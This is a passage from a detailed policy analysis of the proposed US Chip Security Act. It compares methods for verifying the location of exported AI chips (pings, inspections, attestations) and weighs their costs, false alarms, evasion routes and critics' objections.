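| On-site inspection | The exact rack, on the day of the visit | Dummy servers, copied serial numbers | In use, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Company attestation | As good as the company's records | A false statement or forged records | Needs only a form and a rule |

An inspection gives the best evidence of where a chip is at a single moment. Avellar and Grunewald rate both on-site inspections and ping-based checks as highly effective, but call inspections invasive. After the Super Micro case, they advise inspectors to test whether machines run and to check the labels for tampering. In the most thorough inspections, the inspector has a chip switched on and makes it sign a message with the same key a ping uses, which a dummy or a machine with a copied serial number can't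 do. Rehman adds that visits must be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because owners could otherwise prepare.

As a cheaper substitute, an auditor can watch by video and direct someone who carries a camera through the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective. They worry that the video could be AI-generated, so they suggest that auditors ask staff to do unpredictable things, such as holding up a code.

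A company attestation involves no measurement. Avellar and Grunewald don't rate it, but they give their lowest effectiveness score to checks of export documents, which also depend on records that someone could forge. An attestation is most useful when it comes from a company that has physical control of the chips and a lot to lose from lying, such as a large American cloud provider. The June 2026 amendment restricts attestations along these lines.

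Researchers at CSET judged five kinds of method (physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation) by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks passed all four tests. The researchers recommend that BIS at first accept any method that passes, which at present would mean only those two. The committee text is less strict, because it would also let Commerce accept an attestation alone.

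These methods work better together because pings can check thousands of chips every day, and inspectors can visit the few sites where the replies have stopped or slowed down.

### Designs that need new hardware

A ping-based check on existing chips passes through the owner's computers and the public internet, and both make the timing vary. If replies from chips that are where they should be take 5 to 15 milliseconds, a verifier that wants to accept nearly all of them has to allow 15. A smuggler whose connection is as good as the fastest of these then has 10 milliseconds to spare, and each one lets the chip be another 100 km away by fibre. Keeping only the fastest of many replies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

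To get round this, *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, November 2026) proposes building a 5G mobile radio into the same package as the AI chip, so that messages no longer pass through the owner's computers. Each approved data centre would have its own 5G base station, run by a licensed phone company or another independent operator. The verifier would use the base station as the landmark and check with the operator that the chip was connected to it.

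In simulations, the timing of honest replies over ordinary 5G varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip almost 4,000 km away. A special low-delay form of 5G cut the variation to 2.60 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip 260 km away. The verifier then rejected every reply that a smuggler relayed over 300 km of fibre. The researchers simulated one chip on a base station with no other traffic, and they say their results may not hold for a real base station.

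Their chip would also stop working if the checks failed, because each successful check would permit it to run for only a short time. They chose temporary permission because honest replies are occasionally late. In their data, permanently disabling a chip after one late reply would have shut down 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks.

An older idea is to put a separate secure processor next to an existing AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof enclosure. Opening the enclosure could make the chip destroy itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

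Both designs go well beyond what the Chip Security Act would require, and neither could be ready within a year. If Commerce chooses ping-based checks, they will have to use the keys and network connections chips already have.

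## How much smuggling would location checks catch?

The United States has never required location checks on exported AI chips, so there is no record of how many diverted chips they catch. Any answer has to rest on modelling and expert judgement. Most of this comes from two studies of September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, and the paper by Avellar and Grunewald, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) first released in August.

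### Why CSET prefers pings

Of the methods CSET compared, only physical inspections and pings met all four of its criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. A video call, for example, depends on the data-centre owner's honesty, so it isn't much use against people who stage thousands of dummy servers, as prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants did.

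To choose between the two remaining methods, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is good evidence for the ranking because it doesn't depend on a single guess about prices or smuggling rates. But the scenarios are still combinations of assumptions, and pings could be poor value even if they outperform inspections in every scenario.

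CSET thinks the United States could introduce location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

To address some of these, it proposes making pings the main system and sending inspectors to follow up leads, since a slow or missing reply doesn't show what caused it. It also predicts that pings will scale better as exports grow, because the same landmark servers can check more chips, whereas more data centres require more visits.

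After a testing period in which companies choose their own method, BIS could require the best one or continue to let companies choose. A single body would have to know where each chip is meant to be and report when it isn't there, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

The reason for centralising this duty is how liability works now. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them. After three sales, there may be nobody who both knows where a chip should be and has to report it.

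### The IAPS menu

Avellar and Grunewald looked for measures that BIS and companies could introduce within about a year. They settled on ten: six check where chips are, two check who is buying them and two check what the buyer does with them.

| Measure | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Intrusiveness | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Low | Not invasive | Not compared |
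| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Passes |
| Video inspection with fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fails on security |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fails on security |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Fails on security, as a mail-in inspection |
| Ping-based check | High | Not invasive | Passes |
| Stricter checks on customers' identity and ownership | Medium | Not invasive | Not compared |
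| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Not compared |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low | Not invasive | Not compared |
| Audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive | Not compared |

A measure rated "high" is hard for state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and professional brokers to evade. A moderately resourced smuggler acting alone could defeat one rated "low". The authors based the ratings on their judgement and included only measures they already thought cost-effective, which helps explain why most score reasonably well.

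The "high" for pings looks generous. Avellar and Grunewald themselves point out that pings can't locate a chip while it is being shipped or stored, and Transformer reports that investigations have found smuggling typically happens in transit.

CSET recommends pings as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong, and so do Avellar and Grunewald. The studies also agree that someone needs to keep a list of the chips. A licence application shows BIS how many chips a buyer has ordered in total, but not how many should be in a particular building today, and without that number an inspector has little to check the racks against. Avellar and Grunewald want a central register of chips and owners. The June 2026 amendment would allow Commerce to keep one but wouldn't require it.

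Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about returned chips and video. Avellar and Grunewald include both because a measure can be worth having if it makes cheating more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can get round it. CSET applies a stricter standard. Its caution about returned chips seems justified, since Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner might send in a replica or a different chip with a copied serial number.

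IAPS and CSET also disagree about who should run the pings. In the IAPS paper's plan, chip manufacturers set up the landmark servers, and exporters or users start a check when BIS asks for one. CSET would have an independent operator certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's argument is stronger, because Nvidia would otherwise be reporting on its own customers.

IAPS lists a wider range of measures, and even the low-rated ones might have stopped some known cases. Bloomberg reported, according to AI Frontiers, that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. Comparing the order with the company's business would have raised questions before the chips left. The same check would have raised questions about Janford Realtor, the property firm in the Tampa case, but it would not catch a smuggler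 who sets up a plausible cloud company.

### What would the checks cost?

Avellar and Grunewald say the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They took these figures from the 2024 IAPS paper on location verification. Transformer's figures of 100 to 500 servers, at roughly $25,000 each a year, give the same range for the network, but Transformer also attributes them to IAPS, so the two sources don't confirm each other.

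CSET's report gives a range of 39 to 500 servers, according to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. At $25,000 each, 39 servers would cost just under $1 million a year.

Even the top figure, $12.5 million a year, is modest. It comes to $125 per chip across 100,000 chips, or $12.50 across a million, and is about 2.5 per cent of the value of the servers that prosecutors say Company-1 sent to China in a few weeks of 2025.

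But these sums cover only firmware and servers. Data centres would also have to connect their chips to the system, exporters would have to follow up on missing replies, and BIS would have to investigate any that remained unexplained. Avellar and Grunewald considered the burden on companies and BIS but didn't estimate its cost. That burden depends heavily on how often the checks raise false alarms.

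### A false-alarm example

Suppose 100,000 exported chips are subject to checks and smugglers have diverted 5 per cent of them. The checks flag 90 per cent of the diverted chips, but also 2 per cent of the chips that are where they should be. (All of these numbers are illustrative; none comes from a trial.) If p is the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, s the share of those that the checks flag, and f the share of honest chips they flag by mistake, then:

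share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

| | 5% diverted | 0.5% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 5,000 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 4,500 | 450 |
| False flags | 1,900 | 1,990 |
| All flags | 6,400 | 2,440 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 18% |
| Diverted chips missed | 500 | 50 |

The checks are equally accurate in both columns. When diversion is rarer, the number of correct flags falls by nine tenths, but the number of false flags hardly changes because almost all the chips are undiverted in either case. The share of flagged chips that had really been diverted would therefore fall from seven in ten to fewer than two in ten.

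The checks are still useful where diversion is rare. If smugglers have taken 0.5 per cent of the chips, an inspector who picks chips at random has to look at 200, on average, to find one missing. An inspector who picks from the list of flagged chips has to look at five or six. The list is therefore about 37 times as good as chance, compared with 14 times when 5 per cent of the chips are missing.

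Four or five wasted trips to Malaysia for every useful one would be a lot for an agency with few inspectors, though, so most of the sorting has to happen before anyone travels. Flags would help by arriving in groups, because a power cut takes a whole building offline at once and smugglers usually take whole servers. BIS would therefore be reviewing a list of sites rather than individual chips, and could clear many of them with a phone call or an electricity company's records. Under the June amendment, companies would do the first round of sorting themselves, because they would get a reasonable time to explain a failed check before reporting it.

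Repeating the check helps too. If false alarms were independent, only 0.04 per cent of honest chips would fail twice in a row (2 per cent of 2 per cent). In the example with little diversion, that would cut the false flags from 1,990 to about 40, and more than nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice false alarms aren't independent, because a chip behind a broken router will fail both today's check and tomorrow's, so the second check has to come late enough for someone to have fixed the router.

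The rules would also need to define what counts as a failure. If 2 per cent of chips that had not been smuggled failed the location check each day, and every failure counted, each of these chips would raise about seven false alarms a year on average. The Commerce Department could avoid this by counting only chips that had been failing for, say, two weeks.

Diversion rates also vary by country. BIS says the risk is higher than normal in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries in its November rule, so a flag there deserves more attention than one in Ireland.

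The 90 per cent detection rate is the least certain number in the example. It depends on BIS counting a chip that never reports as having failed the check. If half of the diverted chips go to China without being switched on elsewhere first, and the system only monitors chips that have reported at least once, it can catch at most 45 per cent of diverted chips.

### What would the checks miss?

A smuggler can keep a chip from responding to pings instead of faking its location. Investigators would still have a record of when the chip last responded, roughly where it was and who was supposed to have it. In the Megaspeed case, a log of responses might have shown which of the roughly 50,000 missing chips had never been switched on, which had worked for months in Malaysia and then stopped responding, and which were still running at a site Nvidia hadn't counted.

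The same goes for chips that smugglers divert before installation. Pings can't locate chips in a crate, which is why American agents hide trackers in some shipments. But if a server was due to start up in Johor by 1 March and hasn't, the exporter has a reason to call the buyer. A server waiting in a warehouse for its building to get power would also miss its start date, so this check would produce plenty of false alarms too.

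Tampering is more serious because it can make a missing chip look present. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. An attacker who gained control of a landmark server could also falsify its timings. If the deception works, investigators get no lead and would have to discover the smuggling some other way, for example by inspecting a few sites whose chips have been replying normally.

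Avellar and Grunewald's account of nuclear inspections supports this. The International Atomic Energy Agency used to rely heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began using a much broader range of information about each country. If BIS inspected only where pings had failed, it would miss the best smugglers.

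Still, tampering takes skill, equipment and time, and a broker with 2,000 servers would have to do it on a large scale. CSET counts such expenses among the benefits of location checks because they cut into smugglers' profits.

The checks would do little about chips sold before the rule. The bill applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips wouldn't be expected to answer location checks, so a missing reply wouldn't flag them as smuggled.

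In principle, a software or firmware update could add location checks to many older chips. According to R Street Institute, CSET considered whether the chip's hardware, its firmware or ordinary software should sign the replies. Hardware would be the most secure but would exclude chips already in use, and software would be the cheapest but least secure, so CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. But some chips under export control lack the secure component that the method needs, and a smuggler has no reason to install an update.

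Location checks wouldn't reveal who owns a chip or who is using it remotely. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. The chip would answer a location check the same way in both cases. The pings also wouldn't change if a Malaysian firm handed its servers to a Chinese-owned neighbour without the necessary licence. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says pings locate a chip to within about 50 miles, so they couldn't distinguish between companies in Johor Bahru.

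Pings can give some indirect help here. If they confirm that a data centre has 1,000 working H200s, an auditor knows how much computing power its customer records should account for. Avellar and Grunewald's last measure is an audit of this kind, using a cloud company's billing records and logs. When they wrote, American rules didn't directly regulate cloud access. Under the November rule, it now matters which data centres supply a Chinese company with more than about 760 H200s' worth of computing power.

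Avellar and Grunewald also distinguish total use over time from capacity at a given moment. The November threshold concerns capacity, so an auditor would need to know how many chips the customer had at once. A customer could stay below any limit by splitting its work among several cloud companies, and they think the companies would have to share information to notice.

### Finding a chip doesn't bring it back

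BIS can learn from a failed check that a chip may be in China, but the check doesn't give anyone the power to collect it. Selling restricted chips isn't a crime in China, and American inspectors can't enter a data centre in Shenzhen without permission. The bill doesn't require a kill switch either, so the chip would probably keep working.

Avellar and Grunewald stress that their measures detect violations but don't enforce anything by themselves. BIS can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign company, but arrests depend on the Justice Department and usually on another country being willing to extradite. One of the three men charged in the Super Micro case has still not appeared in court.

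An early warning is useful because it can stop later shipments. In another invented example, a front company orders 2,000 servers, to arrive in ten monthly batches of 200, and sends each batch straight to China. The rule gives each server 30 days to make its first reply. On day 30 the first batch misses its deadline, just as the second arrives. The exporter takes two weeks to establish that the buyer has no good explanation, and BIS stops further deliveries on day 45, after the smugglers have received 400 servers. If BIS had relied on a yearly audit, all 2,000 would have gone to China before the auditor came.

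For that to happen, Commerce has to set a deadline for the first reply, keep the duty to report failed checks and act on the report within days. In the real Super Micro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors charged anyone, but servers worth at least $510 million still went to China.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks only make sense if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he wasn't sure it would care for much longer.

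### Would smugglers give up?

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". Avellar and Grunewald expect each measure to add some cost and friction, and these to build up when BIS combines several. That is plausible, but neither claim is based on an observed fall in smuggling.

The effect of location checks on smuggling is hard to predict because it depends on how badly Chinese buyers want the chips, which nobody outside China knows very well. Suppose a broker makes $100,000 on each server that gets through and loses $400,000 on each one that the authorities stop. The broker breaks even if they stop one in five, so the trade no longer pays if location checks raise the risk from 10 to 30 per cent. But Chinese buyers might then offer more. If the profit rises to $200,000 per server, the broker breaks even at one in three,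 and the trade pays again. Brokers beyond the reach of American courts also have less to lose, so it takes a higher risk to deter them.

Past experience gives some reason to doubt how much smuggling location checks would catch. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), published in September 2026 by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, analyzed Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China after four years of controls, and described China's ability to get them as "sustained and adaptive". The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The study doesn't cover location checks directly, since they weren't in force, but it suggests that smugglers look for another route when one closes.

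The obvious ways around location checks would be to use older chips that don't have to reply, or to rent chips that never leave Malaysia. A fall in failed checks could therefore mean that smuggling had become less attractive, or that it had shifted to methods the checks don't detect.

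## What do critics object to, and are they right?

The best-organised opponents of the Chip Security Act are the companies that would have to carry out the checks. Since 2025 the chip industry has argued that location checks are unproven, that mandatory security features could make chips less secure, and that customers will switch to other suppliers. It made most of these arguments about the bill as introduced, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in late March 2026, and some of them no longer apply. Other critics complain that the House has loosened the bill so much that it may never require a location check.

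### Does the technology work?

On 3 March 2026 John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip lobby, said its members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) names both the Senate and House bills. Nvidia and AMD are members.

In a joint letter in July 2025, CCIA and other trade groups urged the House committee to wait until the industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, had evaluated the methods together. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the groups also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. The fund called this a Catch-22, because the technology would have to be deployed before it could be validated at that scale.

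The trade groups had a point in 2025, because a prototype that locates one H100 doesn't show whether the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips behind firewalls and on unreliable connections, some of them owned by people who want to cheat.

Nvidia has since weakened its own side's case. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built software to estimate which country a chip is in. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech*, the tool uses the chips' Confidential Computing features and measures how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers, so it is a form of ping-based check. Nvidia called it Fleet Intelligence and, according to The Decoder, marketed it as a way for customers to manage their fleets of chips. It was optional, and Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

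That changed on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It now described the tool as a way to verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the technology would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", though he added that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

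So location software already runs on 100,000 chips, which is a fairly large number but fewer than the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Customers who chose to install a monitoring tool also had little reason to fake their chips' locations. Google already tracks the AI chips in its data centres for security purposes, according to two people who spoke to Reuters in 2025, but it too has little reason to fake the results, because it is checking its own chips in its own buildings.

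Nvidia may have been more confident in private than its trade association. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed technical safeguards with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the magazine's report to 12 November 2026. This is the recollection of one lawmaker who is promoting the bill. He says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. His account is still believable, because the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and the company has now developed one.

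Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist in Washington, raised two other technical objections in Tech Policy Press in May 2025. He argued that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible on a large scale, and that owners can easily route location signals through proxy networks. No version of the bill requires real-time tracking. A proxy can disguise a chip's network address, but it can't hide the extra time a signed reply takes to arrive from Shenzhen.

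Transformer reported that some critics also thought the 180-day deadline in the bill as introduced was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. The June 2026 amendment allows a year and doesn't oblige the Commerce Department to require anything that needs new hardware.

"Potentially infeasible" is a poor description of the bill as it now stands, because Commerce could satisfy it with inspections or company attestations, which need no new technology. "Untested" is still fair if Commerce chooses pings, because nobody has tried them on a large scale against owners who are trying to hide their chips. The June amendment partly meets the trade groups' request for a review, since Commerce would have to consult the industry and report to Congress before writing the rule.

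### Is a location check a backdoor?

In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. According to PC Gamer, the regulator wanted to know whether the chips had backdoors, or hidden ways for an outsider to get in. Nvidia denied that they did. In Transformer's view, the American proposals to track chips had added to China's suspicions.

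Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, then set out the company's position in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which seemed aimed at American lawmakers as well. He argues that any built-in way to control a chip from outside is a weakness, whoever it is meant for. If American officials can switch off a chip, so can a hacker who steals their credentials or finds a flaw in the mechanism. The same chip designs are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, so one flaw could do damage in many places.

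Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was supposed to keep communications private while letting the government decrypt them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber says the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

This is a good argument against kill switches, but it applies much less to a timed check. Exchanging messages with the chip doesn't let the landmark server access the chip's memory, access the models running on it or turn it off. Hackers who took over the server could falsify a chip's location, but the customer's work would continue. Transformer concluded that neither delay-based checks nor the bill requires a backdoor or a kill switch.

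Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. A timed check is more like letting the dealership find out whether the car is still within 100 km of the showroom. Some drivers would dislike that too, but a thief who stole the dealership's equipment couldn't use it to stop anyone's car.

Reber makes a similar distinction. He writes that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", and that Nvidia supports monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. A legal requirement would make consent a condition of the sale. But Nvidia now plans to impose the same condition on neoclouds abroad, so it can hardly object in principle to compulsory location software.

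Some security concerns remain. In *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, the security engineer Muffett warned that the bill would create openings for supply-chain attacks and attacks like Salt Typhoon, "to no great benefit". In a supply-chain attack, hackers break into a supplier and hide malicious code in the products or updates it sends out. Salt Typhoon was a Chinese hacking campaign against American phone companies that reportedly reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps.

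Location checks would need an extra program, a firmware update and a gap in the data centre's firewall, and each could give attackers a new way in. Nvidia already distributes firmware updates, though, so the bill would add to an existing risk. Outside experts can also look for flaws if the company publishes the code. Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

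The comparison with Salt Typhoon applies better to the records Commerce could keep than to the location pings. Hoefer worried that tracking would create a "global digital footprint" that gave away sensitive sites. A ping that places a chip only within a circle 100 km across gives away little. But all three versions of the bill let Commerce keep a list of where every covered chip is and who uses it, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The danger would be the same if Commerce compiled the list from paper audits instead of pings.

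Critics also fear that the bill could later lead to remote kill switches. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* pointed out in August 2025 that the bill left this possibility open. That was true of the introduced text, but the June amendment no longer directs Commerce to study such measures.

Foster, however, wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip could not connect until its licence was confirmed as valid, according to Newsroom America. Reber's argument would apply fully to that proposal, because anyone who ran or hacked the licensing system could cut off a customer by withdrawing a licence.

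### Would customers go elsewhere?

Neuffer also warned that rushing the bill "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". This concern is as much about the government ordering the checks as about how they work. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* (March 2026) accepts that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make foreigners think Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology.

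If enough buyers then switched to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, the bill would defeat its own purpose. American companies would lose sales, and BIS would know nothing about the chips that replaced theirs.

There is little evidence on how buyers would react, because no government has imposed such a rule. Huang told senators on 3 December that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He knows his customers, but his interest in protecting sales may bias his view.

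The Chinese regulator's reaction to the H20 is a poor guide to how buyers elsewhere would react. Beijing was already steering its companies towards Chinese chips, so it had reason to cast doubt on American ones whatever Congress did. A data-centre owner in Malaysia or Germany has less reason to refuse a check and, for now, few good alternatives. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei and other Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale.

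Nvidia made its own tool compulsory, which suggests that it doesn't expect many foreign neoclouds to leave. This is weak evidence, because the company was under heavy political pressure. It made the announcement the day before House members questioned Huang, and Bloomberg saw it as a break with Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The neoclouds' response over the coming months will be better evidence than either side's predictions.

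#### The burden on honest buyers

Hoefer expected law-abiding companies to spend time and money on tracking systems and false alarms while professional smugglers kept smuggling. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells AI servers in Malaysia, has a similar complaint about the licensing rules of November 2026. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", and worried about "vilifying an entire region".

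But he was keen on location checks if they would help. If promising to install Fleet Intelligence gets his customers approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". He is one seller, but he is the kind Cotton has in mind. Malaysian buyers already need licences, so the question for them is whether a location check would make one easier to get.

Six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive technology support the bill. They wrote to congressional leaders on 18 June 2026 that it would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, NBC News).

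The reasoning is plausible, but BIS doesn't have to relax anything in return. The introduced text only calls for recommendations from Commerce about loosening controls. If BIS kept every existing licence requirement and added location checks, sellers like Rudometkin would have to comply with both.

The burden could also be uneven. Under the June amendment, an American cloud company in Johor might only have to sign an attestation, while a Malaysian competitor nearby might have to answer pings or admit inspectors, unless Commerce also considered it reliable. Malaysian firms could reasonably call that unfair, and the unequal treatment might cause more resentment than the pings.

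Hoefer would rather have closer vetting of customers, stricter oversight of resellers, better monitoring of cloud companies and more cooperation with allies. All of these are compatible with location checks, and vetting alone can miss a convincing front company. When Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang said the end users are "not my customers" and that identifying them is "a real problem".

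#### Is smuggling a big enough problem?

None of these burdens would be justified if hardly any chips were being diverted, and until recently Nvidia said this was so. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion". It called the amount "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power, according to Bot Mutiny.

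Epoch AI's central estimate, about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, contradicts this.

At the Senate hearing, Huang gave a different answer, telling the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* found that he had already lost his earlier certainty when the House questioned him two days before. Huang still says that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That may be true, but location checks are mainly meant for chips that customers resell without telling Nvidia.

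### What do the supporters gain?

The bill's supporters have commercial interests too. The six companies that signed the June letter sell tracking and verification. One of them, GeoComply, checks users' locations for Amazon Prime Video, the BBC, the betting company FanDuel and other clients, so that only people in permitted places can use their services. Its experience is relevant because some gamblers and viewers also try to fake their location.

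The enthusiasm of GeoComply and the other tracking companies isn't evidence that the bill would increase chip sales, because they could win contracts if exporters had to hire someone to verify their chips. They would gain less if exporters used Fleet Intelligence, which is free. CSET's proposal for an independent operator would suit them better.

Other supporters have political aims rather than products to sell. The CAIS Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is concerned with competition with China. Its analyst Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, called location verification a practical way to find out where America's most strategic technology goes.

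James Petrie, one of the experts who say Nvidia could add the checks easily, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute also gives money to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses in the article that cites him. But Nvidia has released a product that does much of what Petrie said was possible, so his claim no longer depends on his employer's reputation.

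### Privacy and foreign data laws

DQ India's article lists privacy among the doubts a mandate would raise abroad. How serious the privacy concern is depends on the kind of check, because each kind gives outsiders different information.

| Check or record | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|
| Ping-based check | Which chip replied, when, and the farthest away it could be |
| On-site audit | What equipment is in the building, and possibly who the customers are |
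| Company attestation | That the company says all its chips are accounted for |
| Commerce's optional record | Each chip's location and current user |

Pings reveal less information than any other method that measures something. Inspections are much more intrusive, so a data-centre owner who cares mainly about privacy should prefer pings. Yet the House added inspections as an alternative to the technology that the industry had criticised.

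European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers information about identifiable people. It would not normally cover the location of a company's server, although a record of users might include a few individuals. Customers that run secret facilities, such as foreign defence ministries, could object more strongly to disclosing where their chips are, and they may not want American inspectors either.

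The legal conflict is more serious in China. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign law-enforcement agencies without the government's approval. If BIS licensed H200s for Alibaba and required regular location checks, Alibaba might need Beijing's permission to let the chips respond. If Beijing refused, the chips would fail the check for a reason unrelated to smuggling.

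The June amendment requires Commerce to address foreign privacy and data-localisation laws in its draft rules but does not specify how. Exempting every country whose laws obstruct location checks would be risky, because a government that wanted to protect smugglers could pass such a law. Commerce could instead make a working location check a condition of the export licence and let the buyer decide whether to accept it.

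### Is the bill too weak?

The industry calls the bill too demanding, but other critics think the House has conceded too much. Rehman objects that any one of the permitted mechanisms is enough to comply and that audits don't have to be unannounced. Foster co-sponsored the bill but plans a stricter law, which suggests that he doesn't consider the bill sufficient either.

The complaint about audits is well founded. Neither the committee text nor the June amendment rules out a yearly audit announced in advance, which would give smugglers time to prepare dummy servers, as the Super Micro suspects allegedly did.

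The later versions also extend the deadlines by six months, during which smugglers would move roughly 140,000 chips at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025. Location checks would have caught only some of them, and a rushed rule might have caught fewer. The extra time is more useful if Commerce tests pings than if it spends a year deciding to accept attestations.

The most serious weakness is how much discretion Commerce has. Under the June amendment, the department writes the report that largely determines its own obligations, and it can leave out the duty to report failed checks. Senators such as Warren who think Commerce has been too close to Nvidia have little reason to trust it with those choices.

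There is a case for not naming one technology in the law, because pings can't reach data centres that are cut off from the internet and a named technology could become outdated. The June amendment also requires the mechanisms to be effective, so a court or a congressional committee could challenge a plainly ineffective rule.

Congress could still make audits harder for smugglers to prepare for by requiring random visits at short notice and having the inspector make the chips authenticate themselves. It could also accept attestations only alongside another check. The June amendment would let Commerce require less of a foreign neocloud than Nvidia now says it will require.

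## Will the bill become law?

The Chip Security Act will probably become law as part of the defence bill for 2027, but as of 4 December 2026 negotiators had not published the text that Congress will vote on. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let them include the act and two other chip bills. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Scott told Fox News on 7 December that he was confident all three could pass in December, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China*.

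The sponsors have until 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends and every unfinished bill dies with it.

### Two attempts in the House

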